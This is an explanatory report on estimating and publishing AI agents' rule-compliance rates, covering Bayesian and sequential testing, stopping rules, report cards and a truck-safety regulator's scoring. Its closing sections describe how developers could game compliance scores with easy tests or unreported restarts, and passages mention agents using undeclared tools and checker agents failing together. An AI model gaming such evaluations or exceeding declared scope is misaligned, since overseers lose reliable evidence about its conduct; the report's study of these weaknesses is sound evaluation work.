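The example agent passed all 12 tests of the rule never to deny being an AI, so the rule of three puts its violation rate below 25%. The exact limit is 22%, so the shortcut is a little too cautious with so few tests. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples above 30. Claiming more than 90% compliance would take 17 more passes with no failures, and more than 95% would take 47 (own arithmetic).

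The same review advises readers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before trusting a report that there were none. For compliance tests, the equivalent question is how many violations the judge misses. If the judge catches only 80% of them and never raises a false alarm, the number of tests needed rises from 59 to 74 (own arithmetic).

### Using partial beliefs cautiously

A company that has tested many similar agents may have good reason to expect compliance, but a full prior can add assumptions that nobody has justified. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem for self-driving cars with *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only a few beliefs, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1%". Many priors fit these beliefs, and the assessor uses the one that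 least supports the claim being assessed.

Let *θ* be the confidence that the failure rate is at most *ε*, and suppose the claim is that the rate is at most *p*, a looser limit than *ε*. If there are no failures, the worst prior puts probability *θ* exactly at *ε* and the rest just above *p*. After *n* tests, the confidence in the claim is then

*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

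Zhao and colleagues ask how many miles a self-driving car must drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as a human driver. The classical answer is 275 million. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human needs 69 million, while one who starts out 10% confident of this needs 476 million.

Suppose a company wants to claim more than 95% compliance and has some confidence that its agent breaks the rule at most 1% of the time. It needs 19 straight passes if that confidence is 90%, 72 if it is 50%, and 125 if it is 10% (own arithmetic). The method can therefore require fewer tests than the classical 59, but only if the company can justify high confidence.

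A violation adds many more tests here than in the classical calculation. Under the worst prior, a good agent almost never breaks the rule, so a single violation is strong evidence that the agent isn't good. If the company thinks no agent could break the rule less often than once in 10,000 cases, one violation raises the number of tests needed from 19 to 137 (own arithmetic). No number of passes can support a claim stricter than the company's stated belief, because that belief doesn't distinguish between rates below 1%.

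Zhao and colleagues also consider a new version of a car whose predecessor has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is certain the new version is no worse needs no further miles. One who is 99% sure needs about 19 million, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million, more than the predecessor needed. This suggests that it is risky for a company to carry old verdicts over to a new model because the update was "probably harmless".

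### Letting early results direct later tests

Testing every rule or prompt equally often wastes tests on those whose results are already clear. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues therefore use the results so far to choose which prompt to run next. They want to know how many prompts in a benchmark have a pass rate above some threshold.

Each prompt has its own Beta posterior, which gives the probability *q* that its pass rate exceeds the threshold. If the prompts are independent, the variance of the number of prompts above the threshold is the sum of their *q*(1 − *q*) values. A prompt contributes most when *q* is 50% and almost nothing when *q* is near 0% or 100%.

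One more run would change *q* to *q*₁ after a pass or *q*₀ after a failure. If the prompt's pass rate is *r*, the expected fall in variance is

*q*(1 − *q*) − [*r* × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁) + (1 − *r*) × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)]

The evaluator runs the prompt with the largest expected fall, updates its posterior and repeats. The true *r* is unknown, so the *greedy* version uses its posterior mean. *Thompson sampling* instead draws a random value from each posterior, so it sometimes picks prompts that the greedy version would skip.

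The researchers compared both versions with running all prompts equally often. On two agent benchmarks, GAIA's web-search questions and ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, the greedy version needed 43–44% fewer runs on average for the same accuracy. It needed over 50% fewer on MT-Bench, where each run recorded which of two models gave the better answer. Thompson sampling did slightly worse than the greedy version, so its random exploration seems not to have helped.

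With a threshold of 95%, there was little gain on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse. The model refused most of the requests more than 95% of the time, but confirming that a request is above such a high threshold takes many runs, and nearly every request needed them. With thresholds of 80% or lower, most requests cleared the threshold quickly, and the greedy version saved 54–84% of the runs.

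A compliance record probably resembles JailbreakBench more than GAIA, because current agents follow most rules most of the time and companies want high compliance rates. A company that requires 95% compliance with every rule may therefore be unable to halve its testing budget.

When the units are rules instead of prompts, each new test of a rule should use a new situation from the stated mix, because running a prompt again mainly gives information about that prompt. A test that stages a threat of self-harm may cost more than an identity check, so the evaluator should divide each test's expected benefit by its cost. Each rule can have its own threshold. Counting the rules above a threshold gives the same weight to a rule whose violation is a minor lapse as to one whose violation could lead to a death.

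### Ten more tests for the example agent

With a uniform prior and a 90% threshold, the greedy calculation shows that the example agent's next test should be on the rule about denying being an AI, which has the largest expected fall in variance at 0.0084. The rule on threats of self-harm is second at 0.0081, followed by reporting mistakes at 0.0013 and identity checks at 0.00003 (own arithmetic).

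The rule on reporting mistakes scores low because the probability that its compliance rate exceeds 90% is only 5%, so the method treats the question as nearly settled. That probability is low mostly because of the uniform prior. With the Beta(9, 1) prior, which is based on other rules, the score for reporting mistakes rises to 0.0078, and the rule on threats of self-harm ranks first with 0.0135 (own arithmetic).

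A company that wants to know the rate itself can look at the variance of each posterior instead. For Beta(*a*, *b*), *m* more tests are expected to multiply the variance by (*a* + *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *m*). The table gives the posterior standard deviation now and the level expected after ten more tests, in percentage points (own arithmetic):

| Rule | Uniform prior, now | After ten tests | Beta(9, 1), now | After ten tests |
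|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Report its own mistakes | 20 | 11.5 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| Pass on threats of self-harm | 28.9 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 6.4 |

Ten more identity checks would barely help for this purpose. Under the uniform prior, ten tests of the rule on reporting mistakes would reduce the variance about 1,900 times as much (own arithmetic).

Severity can be added through the expected harm per conversation, which for each rule is

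how often the situation arises × harm of one violation × violation rate

Each rate contributes its own variance, multiplied by the square of frequency times harm, to the variance of this total. Under Beta(9, 1), ten tests reduce the variance for reporting mistakes and for threats of self-harm by almost the same amount, so the choice between them depends on frequency and harm. If the agent makes a mistake it should report 100 times as often as it meets a threat of self-harm, the self-harm rule, which is untested, comes first when mishandling a threat is more than about 100 times as harmful as hiding a mistake. If identity checks are 5,000 times as common as threats, the self-harm rule comes before the identity-check rule when violating it is more than about 280 times as harmful (own arithmetic). Most companies would probably put the self-harm rule first.

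The number of tests in a batch also matters. Suppose the company will release the agent only if it is 95% sure that the compliance rate for each rule exceeds 90%. Ten passes in ten tests on threats of self-harm would make it only 69% sure under a uniform prior. It needs 28 straight passes, so it should plan for all 28 tests. The company is already 97% sure about identity checks, but there is about a 14% chance that ten more tests would lower this to below 95% (own arithmetic). A rule whose rate is close to the required level can therefore be worth testing again even when that rate is well known.

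### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

An evaluator can also set a target for precision and stop testing a rule once the estimate reaches it. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a UK AI Security Institute program that does this during an evaluation. It fits a hierarchical model as results arrive and stops testing when the credible interval is narrower than a chosen width. It can also apply a *stabilisation criterion*, which ends testing if the interval is still wide but has almost stopped shrinking.

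Pilditch tried it on nine combinations of score type and performance level, each with about 200 items and ten runs per item. The program completed all the planned runs and recorded when it would have stopped, so the shortened and full results came from the same data. Stopping at a width of five percentage points would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, and between 59% and 84% for pass/fail scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, stopping early changed the average score by 0.006, and the largest change was 0.022.

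These savings come from evaluations with about 2,000 planned runs. At optstop's default 97% credibility, an interval five points wide takes about 360 independent tests for a rule with 95% compliance (own arithmetic). Optstop could save a company from running thousands of identity checks, but it can't usefully shorten testing for a rule with only three tests. The stabilisation criterion is also risky for compliance claims because it can stop testing while a serious violation rate remains plausible.

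When the estimated score is below 1%, Optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so testing continues for longer. Pilditch designed this safeguard for tests of dangerous abilities, where a rare success matters. Compliance tests need it for rare violations, but a rule that is rarely violated scores near 100%, which doesn't trigger the safeguard by default. Testers can fix this by recording a violation as 1 and a pass as 0. They can also group rules by severity and set a narrower target for the serious ones.

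A narrow interval can still miss the true rate. In one of Pilditch's simulations, 94% credible intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. Pilditch also warns that stopping decisions may be invalid if evaluators choose items adaptively or the model changes during testing. Evaluators who use early results to choose which rule to test should therefore still pick the situations within each rule at random.

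### Stopping when the results look good

Statisticians disagree about how harmful it is for testers to check the record after every test and stop as soon as it supports the claim they want. Stopping this way doesn't change the Bayesian formula, because the probability of a given sequence of verdicts doesn't depend on why testing stopped. After 59 passes, the posterior is the same whether the testers planned 59 tests or stopped because they liked the result.

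*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the coverage of ordinary confidence intervals holds when the number of tests is fixed in advance and may fail when the results determine that number. Suppose an agent complies exactly 95% of the time, so a claim of "above 95%" is false. If the plan is fixed at 59 tests with no violations allowed, the agent has a 4.8% chance of passing. If the testers instead carry on after a violation and accept one violation in 93 tests, the chance that they make the false claim rises to 7.5%. It rises to 9.3% if they also accept two in 124, and to 11.7% if they keep extending in this way up to 200 tests (own arithmetic). Each extension looks harmless because each record would have been good enough if that number of tests had been fixed in advance.

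Using a posterior doesn't prevent this. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (Schultzberg and Frånberg, 2026) shows that, under a flat prior, stopping once the posterior probability reaches a threshold gives the same false positives as repeatedly checking an ordinary test.

Bayesians reply that we should ask how often the claim is true among all the agents it is made about. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder simulated experiments that continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 or the sample reached 25. Even with early stopping, a hypothesis with calculated odds of, say, 3.5 to 1 was true about 3.5 times as often as it was false.

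de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, accept Rouder's result but point out that the simulation drew its true values from the prior used in the analysis. They repeated it with default priors, chosen for convenience, and found that the odds could become misleading under early stopping when they fixed some of the true values instead. They conclude that only someone whose prior adequately represents their beliefs can fully rely on the Bayesian defence.

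Their objection applies to most compliance scores, since a uniform prior rarely matches what evaluators believe. A company can still use the posterior to plan its own tests. But a regulator or customer who doesn't share the company's prior has good reason to want a limit on false claims that holds however the company decided when to stop testing.

### Evidence that testers can check at any time

One way to get such a limit is to compare two possible compliance rates after every test. To show that a rate is above 95%, a tester could compare 99% with 95%. The tester starts with a ratio of 1 and multiplies it by 0.99/0.95 (about 1.04) after each pass and by 0.01/0.05 (0.2) after each violation. If the ratio reaches 20, the tester claims that the rate is above 95%.

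If the true rate is 95% or lower, the ratio doesn't grow on average. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 to 1 in 20, however often the tester checks. Schultzberg and Frånberg recommend stopping rules of this kind, based on a *Bayes factor*, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. These are the total tests needed to claim more than 95% compliance (own arithmetic):

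| Violations | Number of tests fixed in advance | Checking after every test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 73 |
| One | 93 | 113 |
| Two | 124 | 153 |

Being able to check the results during testing means that an agent with a clean record needs 14 more tests to qualify, but an unlucky failure doesn't end the attempt. An agent that complies 99% of the time will eventually qualify, after about 120 tests on average. One that complies 97% of the time also deserves to qualify, but has only about a 50% chance of ever doing so, however long testing continues (own arithmetic). Comparing 95% with a rate lower than 99% would help the 97% agent but slow down the 99% one.

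A *confidence sequence* gives a range instead of a yes-or-no claim. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of intervals that are valid together over an unlimited number of observations. For a 95% confidence sequence, this means there is at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true rate. Testers can therefore stop whenever they like and report the latest interval.

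*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) shows how to get one from a posterior. For each possible rate, the evaluator divides the prior density by the posterior density, and keeps the rates where the result is below 20. The true rate stays in the range with at least 95% probability even if the prior is a poor description of the evaluator's beliefs, although a poor prior makes the range wider. With a uniform prior, the example agent's ranges are (own arithmetic):

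| Rule | Record | Credible interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | 188 in 200 | 89.8–96.5% | 86.3–98.2% |
| Ask for approval | 19 in 20 | 76.2–98.8% | 65.8–99.99% |
| Never deny being an AI | 12 in 12 | 75.3–99.8% | 62.9–100% |
| Report its own mistakes | 2 in 3 | 19–93% | 7–99.6% |

For identity checks, the range is nearly twice as wide. Simpler formulas give even wider ranges. One in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which divides the 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points, gives a margin of 19 points either way after 200 tests (own arithmetic). That formula works for any score between 0 and 1, but pass/fail verdicts allow much narrower ranges. Evaluators who also use earlier results to choose which situations to run need a method designed for selective sampling, such as *CELEUS* (2026).

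None of these guarantees holds when developers stop at the first violation, change the agent's instructions and begin a new series of tests, as they often do. Suppose the agent complies 95% of the time and the changes have no effect. Each attempt at 59 straight passes has a 4.8% chance of success, so the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 39%. A developer that expects to need up to ten attempts could divide the 5% error allowance equally among them, which would require 104 straight passes each time (own arithmetic). It should also publish the number of attempts, because a reader who sees only the final clean record can't tell how many failed attempts came before it.

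## Choosing a score that is accurate and can be explained

Once a company has its verdicts, it still has to choose which figure to publish for each rule. People who ask for a score they can understand may want different things. A regulator may want to recompute it from the record. A developer may want to know what one more violation would do to it. A customer deciding whether to trust the agent mostly needs to see how much evidence there is. The table compares the main scores on all of these (own arithmetic):

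| Score | Can a reader recompute it? | What one more violation does | Does it show how much evidence there is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | Yes, from two counts | Approval falls from 95% to 90%, reporting mistakes from 67% to 50% | No |
| Weighted average, *w* = 0.1 | Yes, from the ordered verdicts and the starting score | Any score loses a tenth of its value | No |
| Single-rule posterior, uniform prior | Yes, from two counts and the prior | Approval falls from 91% to 87%, reporting mistakes from 60% to 50% | Yes, through its interval |
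| Hierarchical estimate | Only with every rule's record and the software | Depends on the other rules | Partly, because the interval also reflects other rules' tests |

The weighted average is the simplest way to tell developers how likely the agent is to break a rule next time. But it doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In the earlier example, asking for approval and reporting mistakes both scored 0.90 despite having different amounts of evidence.

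The hierarchical estimate is hard to check because a rule's score can change without anyone testing that rule. In the earlier fit that gave every rule 94.2%, ten more violations on identity checks would lower the score for threats of self-harm to 91.1% (own arithmetic). The change is statistically reasonable, since the agent has turned out to be less compliant in general. But the team responsible for the self-harm rule couldn't explain the change from their own records or do anything about it.

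### Accuracy after five tests

The *root-mean-square error* is the square root of the average squared error over all possible test results. It is the typical error used earlier to compare the raw rate with the uniform-prior mean.

Take the posterior mean with a uniform prior after five tests of an agent that complies 95% of the time. The estimate is (passes + 1)/7. The agent passes 4.75 tests on average, so the estimate averages 5.75/7, or 82.1%, which is 12.9 points too low. The number of passes has variance 5 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.2375, and dividing by 7² gives the estimate a variance of 0.0048. The average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

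0.1286² + 0.0048 = 0.0214

The square root is 0.146, or about 15 percentage points. The same calculation gives these errors, in percentage points, for the other scores (own arithmetic):

| True compliance rate | Raw rate | Posterior mean, uniform prior | Posterior mean, Beta(9, 1) | Weighted average from 1, *w* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 | 14 | 6 | 2 |
| 95% | 10 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 18 | 15 | 9 | 14 |
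| 50% | 22 | 16 | 28 | 31 |

The two optimistic methods are the most accurate when the agent nearly always complies and the least accurate when it breaks the rule half the time. After five tests, the starting score still makes up 59% of the weighted average, so the average is accurate at 99% compliance mostly because the starting score was already close to the true rate.

If the true compliance rate is 95%, the raw rate's error falls to 1.5 percentage points after 200 tests, while the weighted average's error stays at 5 points (own calculation).

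Averaging the error over a whole list of rules makes an optimistic prior look better than it is. Suppose the agent follows some rules 95% of the time and the rest only half the time. With five tests per rule, Beta(9, 1) has the smallest average squared error of the four methods as long as fewer than about 22% of the rules are followed only half the time (own arithmetic). Yet its errors are largest on those rules, which are the ones developers most need to find. An evaluator who chooses a method by its average error could therefore choose the one that hides the most serious faults.

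The ranking also changes when the agent changes. In the earlier example, an update cut a rule's compliance rate from 95% to 70%, and testers had 200 old tests and ten new ones. The full-history posterior then has a typical error of 23 percentage points, compared with 13 for both the weighted average and a posterior restarted at the update. If the update had changed nothing, the typical error would be 1.5 points for the full-history posterior, 5 for the weighted average and 9 for the restarted posterior (own arithmetic).

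### How a truck-safety regulator chose

The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which oversees truck and bus companies (carriers), has had to choose between a simple score and a statistical model. Since 2010 it has used a Safety Measurement System to decide which carriers to investigate. The system weights and adds up the violations that inspectors find on the road, then ranks each carrier against its peers in several categories. The carriers it picks out have a crash rate 61% higher than the rest.

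In 2017 a panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the system at the request of Congress. The National Academies' *New Report Finds FMCSA’s Safety Measurement System to Be Conceptually Sound* (2017) recommended spending two years on a more principled replacement based on *item response theory*. The theory comes from educational testing, which uses it to infer a pupil's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. FMCSA would use the model to infer a carrier's underlying safety from its pattern of violations. The panel advised FMCSA to adopt the model only if it performed well in tests.

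FMCSA built the model, tested it on its own inspection data and rejected it. FMCSA's *Revised Carrier Safety Measurement System* (2023) gives five reasons:

- The model was heavily biased towards picking out small carriers with few inspections.
- It didn't adjust for how much carriers drive, so the carriers it picked out for unsafe driving had much lower crash rates than those the existing system found.
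- Most carriers and members of the public wouldn't understand it.
- A carrier couldn't compute its own result, or see how a particular violation had affected it.
- It took four weeks to run, compared with two days.

When FMCSA applied the existing system's minimum data requirements to the model, the two gave similar results. TTNews' *Transportation Experts Divided on FMCSA’s Rejection of IRT* presents complexity as the main reason for rejecting the model. The notice supports a slightly different reading, that the model was both harder to explain and no better at finding dangerous carriers. We can't tell from this case whether FMCSA would have adopted a complex model that was clearly more accurate. The comparison also wasn't independent, because FMCSA had run the existing system for over a decade.

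The existing system isn't fully transparent either. A carrier's percentile depends on how its peers perform, so it can change even when the carrier's own record doesn't. Percentiles also used to jump when a carrier moved into a different comparison group, and FMCSA decided to remove those jumps.

FMCSA's *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024) reports that only seven public commenters addressed the rejected model, and five of them supported rejecting it. The Truck Safety Coalition disagreed and suggested running the model alongside the simple system. A company could do the same for an AI agent, publishing simple scores and keeping a hierarchical model for internal forecasts.

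FMCSA made its already simple system simpler by combining 959 kinds of violation into about 116 groups and replacing severity weights from 1 to 10 with weights of 1 or 2. By FMCSA's own analysis, the revised system picks out 3% more carriers, and the carriers it picks out have a crash rate 10% higher than those the old system picked out. Simplifying the system does not seem to have made it less accurate. FMCSA could check this against crash records, but a company that simplifies its scores for an AI agent will often have no comparable measure of harm.

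### What readers make of a range

Companies may worry that publishing a range will make people trust the estimate less. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this with short texts about unemployment, tigers and global temperature. Some of the 1,122 participants saw only an estimate, some also saw a numerical range, and others read that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

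The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by about three quarters of a standard deviation. The numerical range lowered it by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, which could have been chance. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with COVID-19 figures and 10,519 people in 12 countries. A range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source, while a bare statement that the number was uncertain could lower both. They advise giving a range wherever possible.

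Even with a range, readers may not see how uncertain a number is. In a second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range's width, with no clear effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. They suggest that, without context, readers couldn't tell whether a range was wide. Someone who sees "19–93%" for reporting mistakes and "90–97%" for identity checks may therefore notice that both scores are uncertain but miss that the first is much less certain.

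These experiments measured trust and perceived uncertainty, not decisions, and didn't test whether readers understand counts or labels such as "not enough evidence". A label could supply the missing context, but it should appear next to the numbers because on its own it is as vague as the sentence that lowered trust.

### A report card for the example agent

The card below applies this to the example agent, with a requirement of 90% for every rule. The dates, all in 2026, are invented, and the ranges were calculated for this report.

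| Rule | Passes | Estimate | Range | Last test | 90% requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | 188 in 200 | 94% | 90.5–96.5% | 5 October | Met |
| Keep system prompt confidential | 57 in 60 | 95% | 87.6–98.6% | 21 September | Not enough evidence |
| Ask for approval | 19 in 20 | 95% | 78.4–99.7% | 2 October (failed) | Not enough evidence |
| Never deny being an AI | 12 in 12 | 100% | 77.9–100% | 14 March | Not enough evidence |
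| Report its own mistakes | 2 in 3 | 67% | 14–98% | 9 September (failed) | Not enough evidence |
| Pass on threats of self-harm | no tests | none | 0–100% | never | Not tested |

The estimate is the raw rate. It has a smaller error than the uniform-prior mean when compliance is high, and anyone can check it. The counts and the range beside it show how much evidence there is.

The range is a Clopper–Pearson interval that leaves out 5% at each end. It is wider than the alternatives, but it doesn't depend on a prior that the company chose. The range determines the label. The agent has met the requirement if the whole range is above 90%, and has failed it if the whole range is below 90%. Otherwise there isn't enough evidence.

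A few tests can show that an agent fails the requirement, but not that it meets the requirement. If the agent had violated the rule on reporting mistakes in two of the three tests, the upper end of the range would have been about 86% and the label would have been "not met". If it had passed all three, the lower end would have been 37%, too low to show that it meets the requirement (own arithmetic).

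Replacing the missing evidence would be fairly cheap. If the agent passed every new test, it would need 16 more on confidentiality, 26 on approval, 17 on denying being an AI, 43 on reporting mistakes and 29 on threats of self-harm. That is 131 tests, or about $240 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average cost per run (own arithmetic). These numbers assume the company fixed its test totals before testing began, so a company that decides now to extend its tests would need somewhat more.

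A card also needs to state what it covers. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes certificates for multi-agent systems that name the mix of tasks, the model versions and the way the agents are connected, and make no claim beyond them. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) would add the method, a digital signature and a date by which someone has to repeat the measurement. In its worked example, that date is ninety days after issue. If the example agent's company gave each test the same lifetime, the twelve tests from March would already have expired. For an AI agent, the card should also identify the judge and give its error rates.

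Bhardwaj and colleagues also give a reason for keeping hierarchical estimates out of the label. They sort reliability figures by the evidence behind them, and treat any figure from a fitted statistical model as a diagnostic, which developers can report but never certify. They prove that if the model is wrong in a way that overstates reliability, the chance that its lower limit is valid falls towards zero as data accumulate, because the limit becomes more precise around a value that is too high.

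A company should test any rule marked "not tested", because a blank row puts no pressure on the company. Two groups similarly objected that the truck-safety system overlooks carriers that inspectors have never reviewed. FMCSA replied that it audits new carriers and uses a separate tool to direct inspectors to carriers with little recent inspection history. A company could likewise decide that no rule may stay untested for more than one release.

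### Ranking rules by mean or by lower limit

People who read a report card will often sort it, and the order depends on which figure they use. The table shows the posterior mean and 5% quantile with the Beta(9, 1) prior, which assumes 90% compliance, beside the lower end of the card's range (own arithmetic):

| Rule | Mean | 5% quantile | Lower limit from the rule's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never deny being an AI | 95.5% | 86.7% | 77.9% |
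| Keep system prompt confidential | 94.3% | 89.1% | 87.6% |
| Verify identity | 93.8% | 90.9% | 90.5% |
| Ask for approval | 93.3% | 84.7% | 78.4% |
| Pass on threats of self-harm | 90% | 71.7% | 0% |
| Report its own mistakes | 84.6% | 66.1% | 14% |

When rules are ranked by mean, the untested rule is only about three points behind asking for approval, so it doesn't stand out as a problem. Ranking by the 5% quantile widens the gap to 13 points and moves identity checks from third to first. But the untested rule still ranks above reporting mistakes, because a favourable prior can raise the lower end of a posterior as well as its middle. The untested rule comes last only when the ranking uses a lower limit calculated only from each rule's own tests. A company that wants to treat untested rules as suspect should rank by that limit.

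The mean is better for forecasting the number of violations, because adding up lower limits would predict far too many. It also works for comparing two versions of an agent that took the same tests.

The lower limit suits release decisions, where the company has to show that the agent complies. It works poorly for choosing what to repair, because developers who worked from the bottom of that list would start with threats of self-harm, where nobody has yet found a fault. They would do better to start with rules that have known violations and let testers examine the untested ones.

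### What a single number hides

Readers also like a single overall score, but such a score can hide a rule that the agent often breaks, as the example agent's overall pass rate did.

*Weights* can make an important rule count for more, but they can't make up for missing evidence. Suppose the company gives the rule on threats of self-harm half of the total weight. If it then changes its estimate for that rule from 50% (the uniform prior) to 90% (Beta(9, 1)), the overall score rises by 20 points (own arithmetic) without any new tests.

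FMCSA also merged a category that had little data with a larger one. Inspectors rarely recorded drug and alcohol violations, and the carriers this category identified had only 5.51 crashes per 100 vehicles. The rate was 10.32 for carriers identified by the unsafe driving category, and it rose to 10.63 when FMCSA combined the two categories. The merged category is therefore better at finding carriers that crash, but two groups objected that it could make carriers whose drivers use drugs or alcohol harder to identify. Similarly, merging an agent's self-harm rule with more common safety rules could make it harder to see how well the agent follows the self-harm rule, which the company probably wants to know.

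A *hard rule* is one where a single violation should override a good average. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish hard rules from soft rules in their "behavioural contracts". Any violation of a hard rule breaches the contract, but the contract allows a violation of a soft rule if the agent recovers within a set number of steps. For the example agent, asking for approval before an irreversible action would be a hard rule, since asking afterwards is no use. Reporting mistakes could be a soft rule, if a report two messages later still lets the customer put things right.

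Their framework also includes a merged reliability index, which shows why this distinction matters:

0.35 × compliance + 0.25 × stability + 0.20 / (1 + number of violations) + 0.20 × performance under stress

The first violation lowers the third term from 0.20 to 0.10, whether the agent deleted an account without approval or made a minor slip. All later violations together can lower it by at most another 0.10 (own arithmetic). The index can help track an agent over time, but someone who needs to know whether the agent broke a hard rule has to look at the contract.

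AgentTrust, a tool that checks whether agents stay within the abilities they declare, builds the override into its score. According to Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026), AgentTrust sends an agent requests inside, outside and just beyond its declared scope, then examines its replies and the tools it used. If the agent uses a declared tool on a request it should have refused, AgentTrust halves its score for that request. If the agent uses an undeclared tool even once, AgentTrust sets its whole trust score to zero, because Red Hat reasons that none of the agent's other scores can then be trusted.

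A zero gets attention, but an agent's chance of receiving one depends on how many requests the testers send. An agent that uses an undeclared tool 1% of the time has an 82% chance of avoiding a zero over 20 requests, but only a 13% chance over 200 (own arithmetic). A company could therefore protect its score by testing less. A single mistake by the judge could also give a compliant agent a zero. It would be safer to keep the rate for each hard rule, show any violation separately and have a person confirm it.

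A less drastic option is a *gate*, in which compliance with hard rules controls how much credit an agent gets for satisfying softer preferences. *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents trade in live markets with simulated money, combines its hard trading limits and softer preferences this way. GPT-5.4 scored 0.634 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.847, although both earned a return of about 5.7% or 5.8%. A ranking by profit would have hidden that difference. The combined score doesn't show which kind of rule an agent broke, so the benchmark also reports the pass rate on hard rules, which was 68% for GPT-5.4.

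*Correlated errors* make a merged score less certain than it looks. Suppose each of 200 rules has an estimate with a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 0.35 points. If the errors for any two rules have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error is 1.6 points (own arithmetic). Such correlations are likely if one conversation tests several rules or if the judge is too strict on all of them.

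Sokolov and colleagues measured the effect for a different kind of compliance score, which combines a model's accuracy, robustness and explainability. In one example, they multiplied the scores of two models evaluated on the same 300 loan applications and got 0.827, with a 95% interval from 0.787 to 0.867. Treating the two scores as independent gave an interval from 0.796 to 0.857, which is 23.6% narrower. If the required score were 0.79, the system would pass based on the narrower interval, but the correct interval extends below 0.79, so the decision would still be open. In a simulated system that checked an agent's actions both before and after it took them, assuming independence made the interval 11% too narrow.

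Assuming independence can also make the interval too wide. It usually did, slightly, when the three measures were merged for a single model. Because the error can go in either direction, adding a standard margin won't fix it. Resampling whole conversations, with all their verdicts together, accounts for the correlations.

Correlation matters even more when one agent checks another. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to a second. When both used the same model, they failed together in 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Using a different model as the checker reduced this overlap. Suppose an agent and its checker each fail 10% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail in 1% of tasks, but with a 90% overlap both would fail in about 9.5% (own arithmetic). Multiplying the two failure rates would therefore make the safeguard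 look almost ten times as good as it is.

### What developers should disclose

Outsiders need more than test results. Chan, writing for the research organisation GovAI, wants developers to keep reporting adherence after release, with separate results for each smaller behaviour that a specification lists under a broader one. Developers could publish these results in regular reports, updates to existing safety documents or a live dashboard. On the report card, results from real conversations would need their own column, because they come from a different mix of situations than staged tests.

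Chan also proposes a public record of serious violations. Each entry would give the severity, how the developer investigated, what it repaired and what it changed to prevent a repeat. The entries could link to the behaviour in the specification that the model violated. The record would be especially useful for threats of self-harm, where a single real case may be the only evidence. But it wouldn't give a violation rate unless the developer also estimated how many such threats the agent had received.

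Another proposal is to describe the process behind the numbers, including the target level of adherence and who is responsible for reaching it. If a company publishes a 90% target before it has the results, it can't later lower the target to 85% without anyone noticing.

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Attackers could use a list of monitoring measures to get around safeguards, and some training methods are commercially valuable. Chan suggests that government clients could receive fuller versions than the public does. Outsiders would still find it hard to verify the figures, and results from different developers might not be comparable even for behaviours with the same name. Pressure to show good results could also lead developers to write vaguer specifications or leave out the hardest behaviours. For example, a company could raise its card's share of "met" labels by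 dropping the rule on reporting mistakes, so the card should list any rules removed since the last edition.

### Gaming a published formula

A company can exploit a formula that readers can recompute. The example agent's rule on asking for approval needs 26 more passes to change its label from "not enough evidence" to "met". The company could get them by running 26 easy tests, each with a polite customer who wants a small refund and is happy to wait. Passing 100 such tests would bring the record to 119 passes in 120 and raise the lower limit from 78% to 96% (own arithmetic). The agent might still delete accounts without asking whenever a customer is in a hurry.

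In a similar example from truck safety, FMCSA's formula adjusts for how far a carrier's vehicles travel, using mileage that carriers report themselves. When FMCSA raised the mileage limit for this adjustment, a safety group warned that carriers could benefit from overstating their mileage. FMCSA replied with evidence that some carriers do drive that far, but didn't address the incentive to exaggerate.

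The safeguards described earlier are a better defence against gaming than a secret formula. They limit what the company can choose by requiring a mix of situations declared before testing, separate counts for refunds and deletions, and conversations that an outsider picks at random. Keeping the formula secret would also prevent some gaming, but nobody outside the company could check the score.
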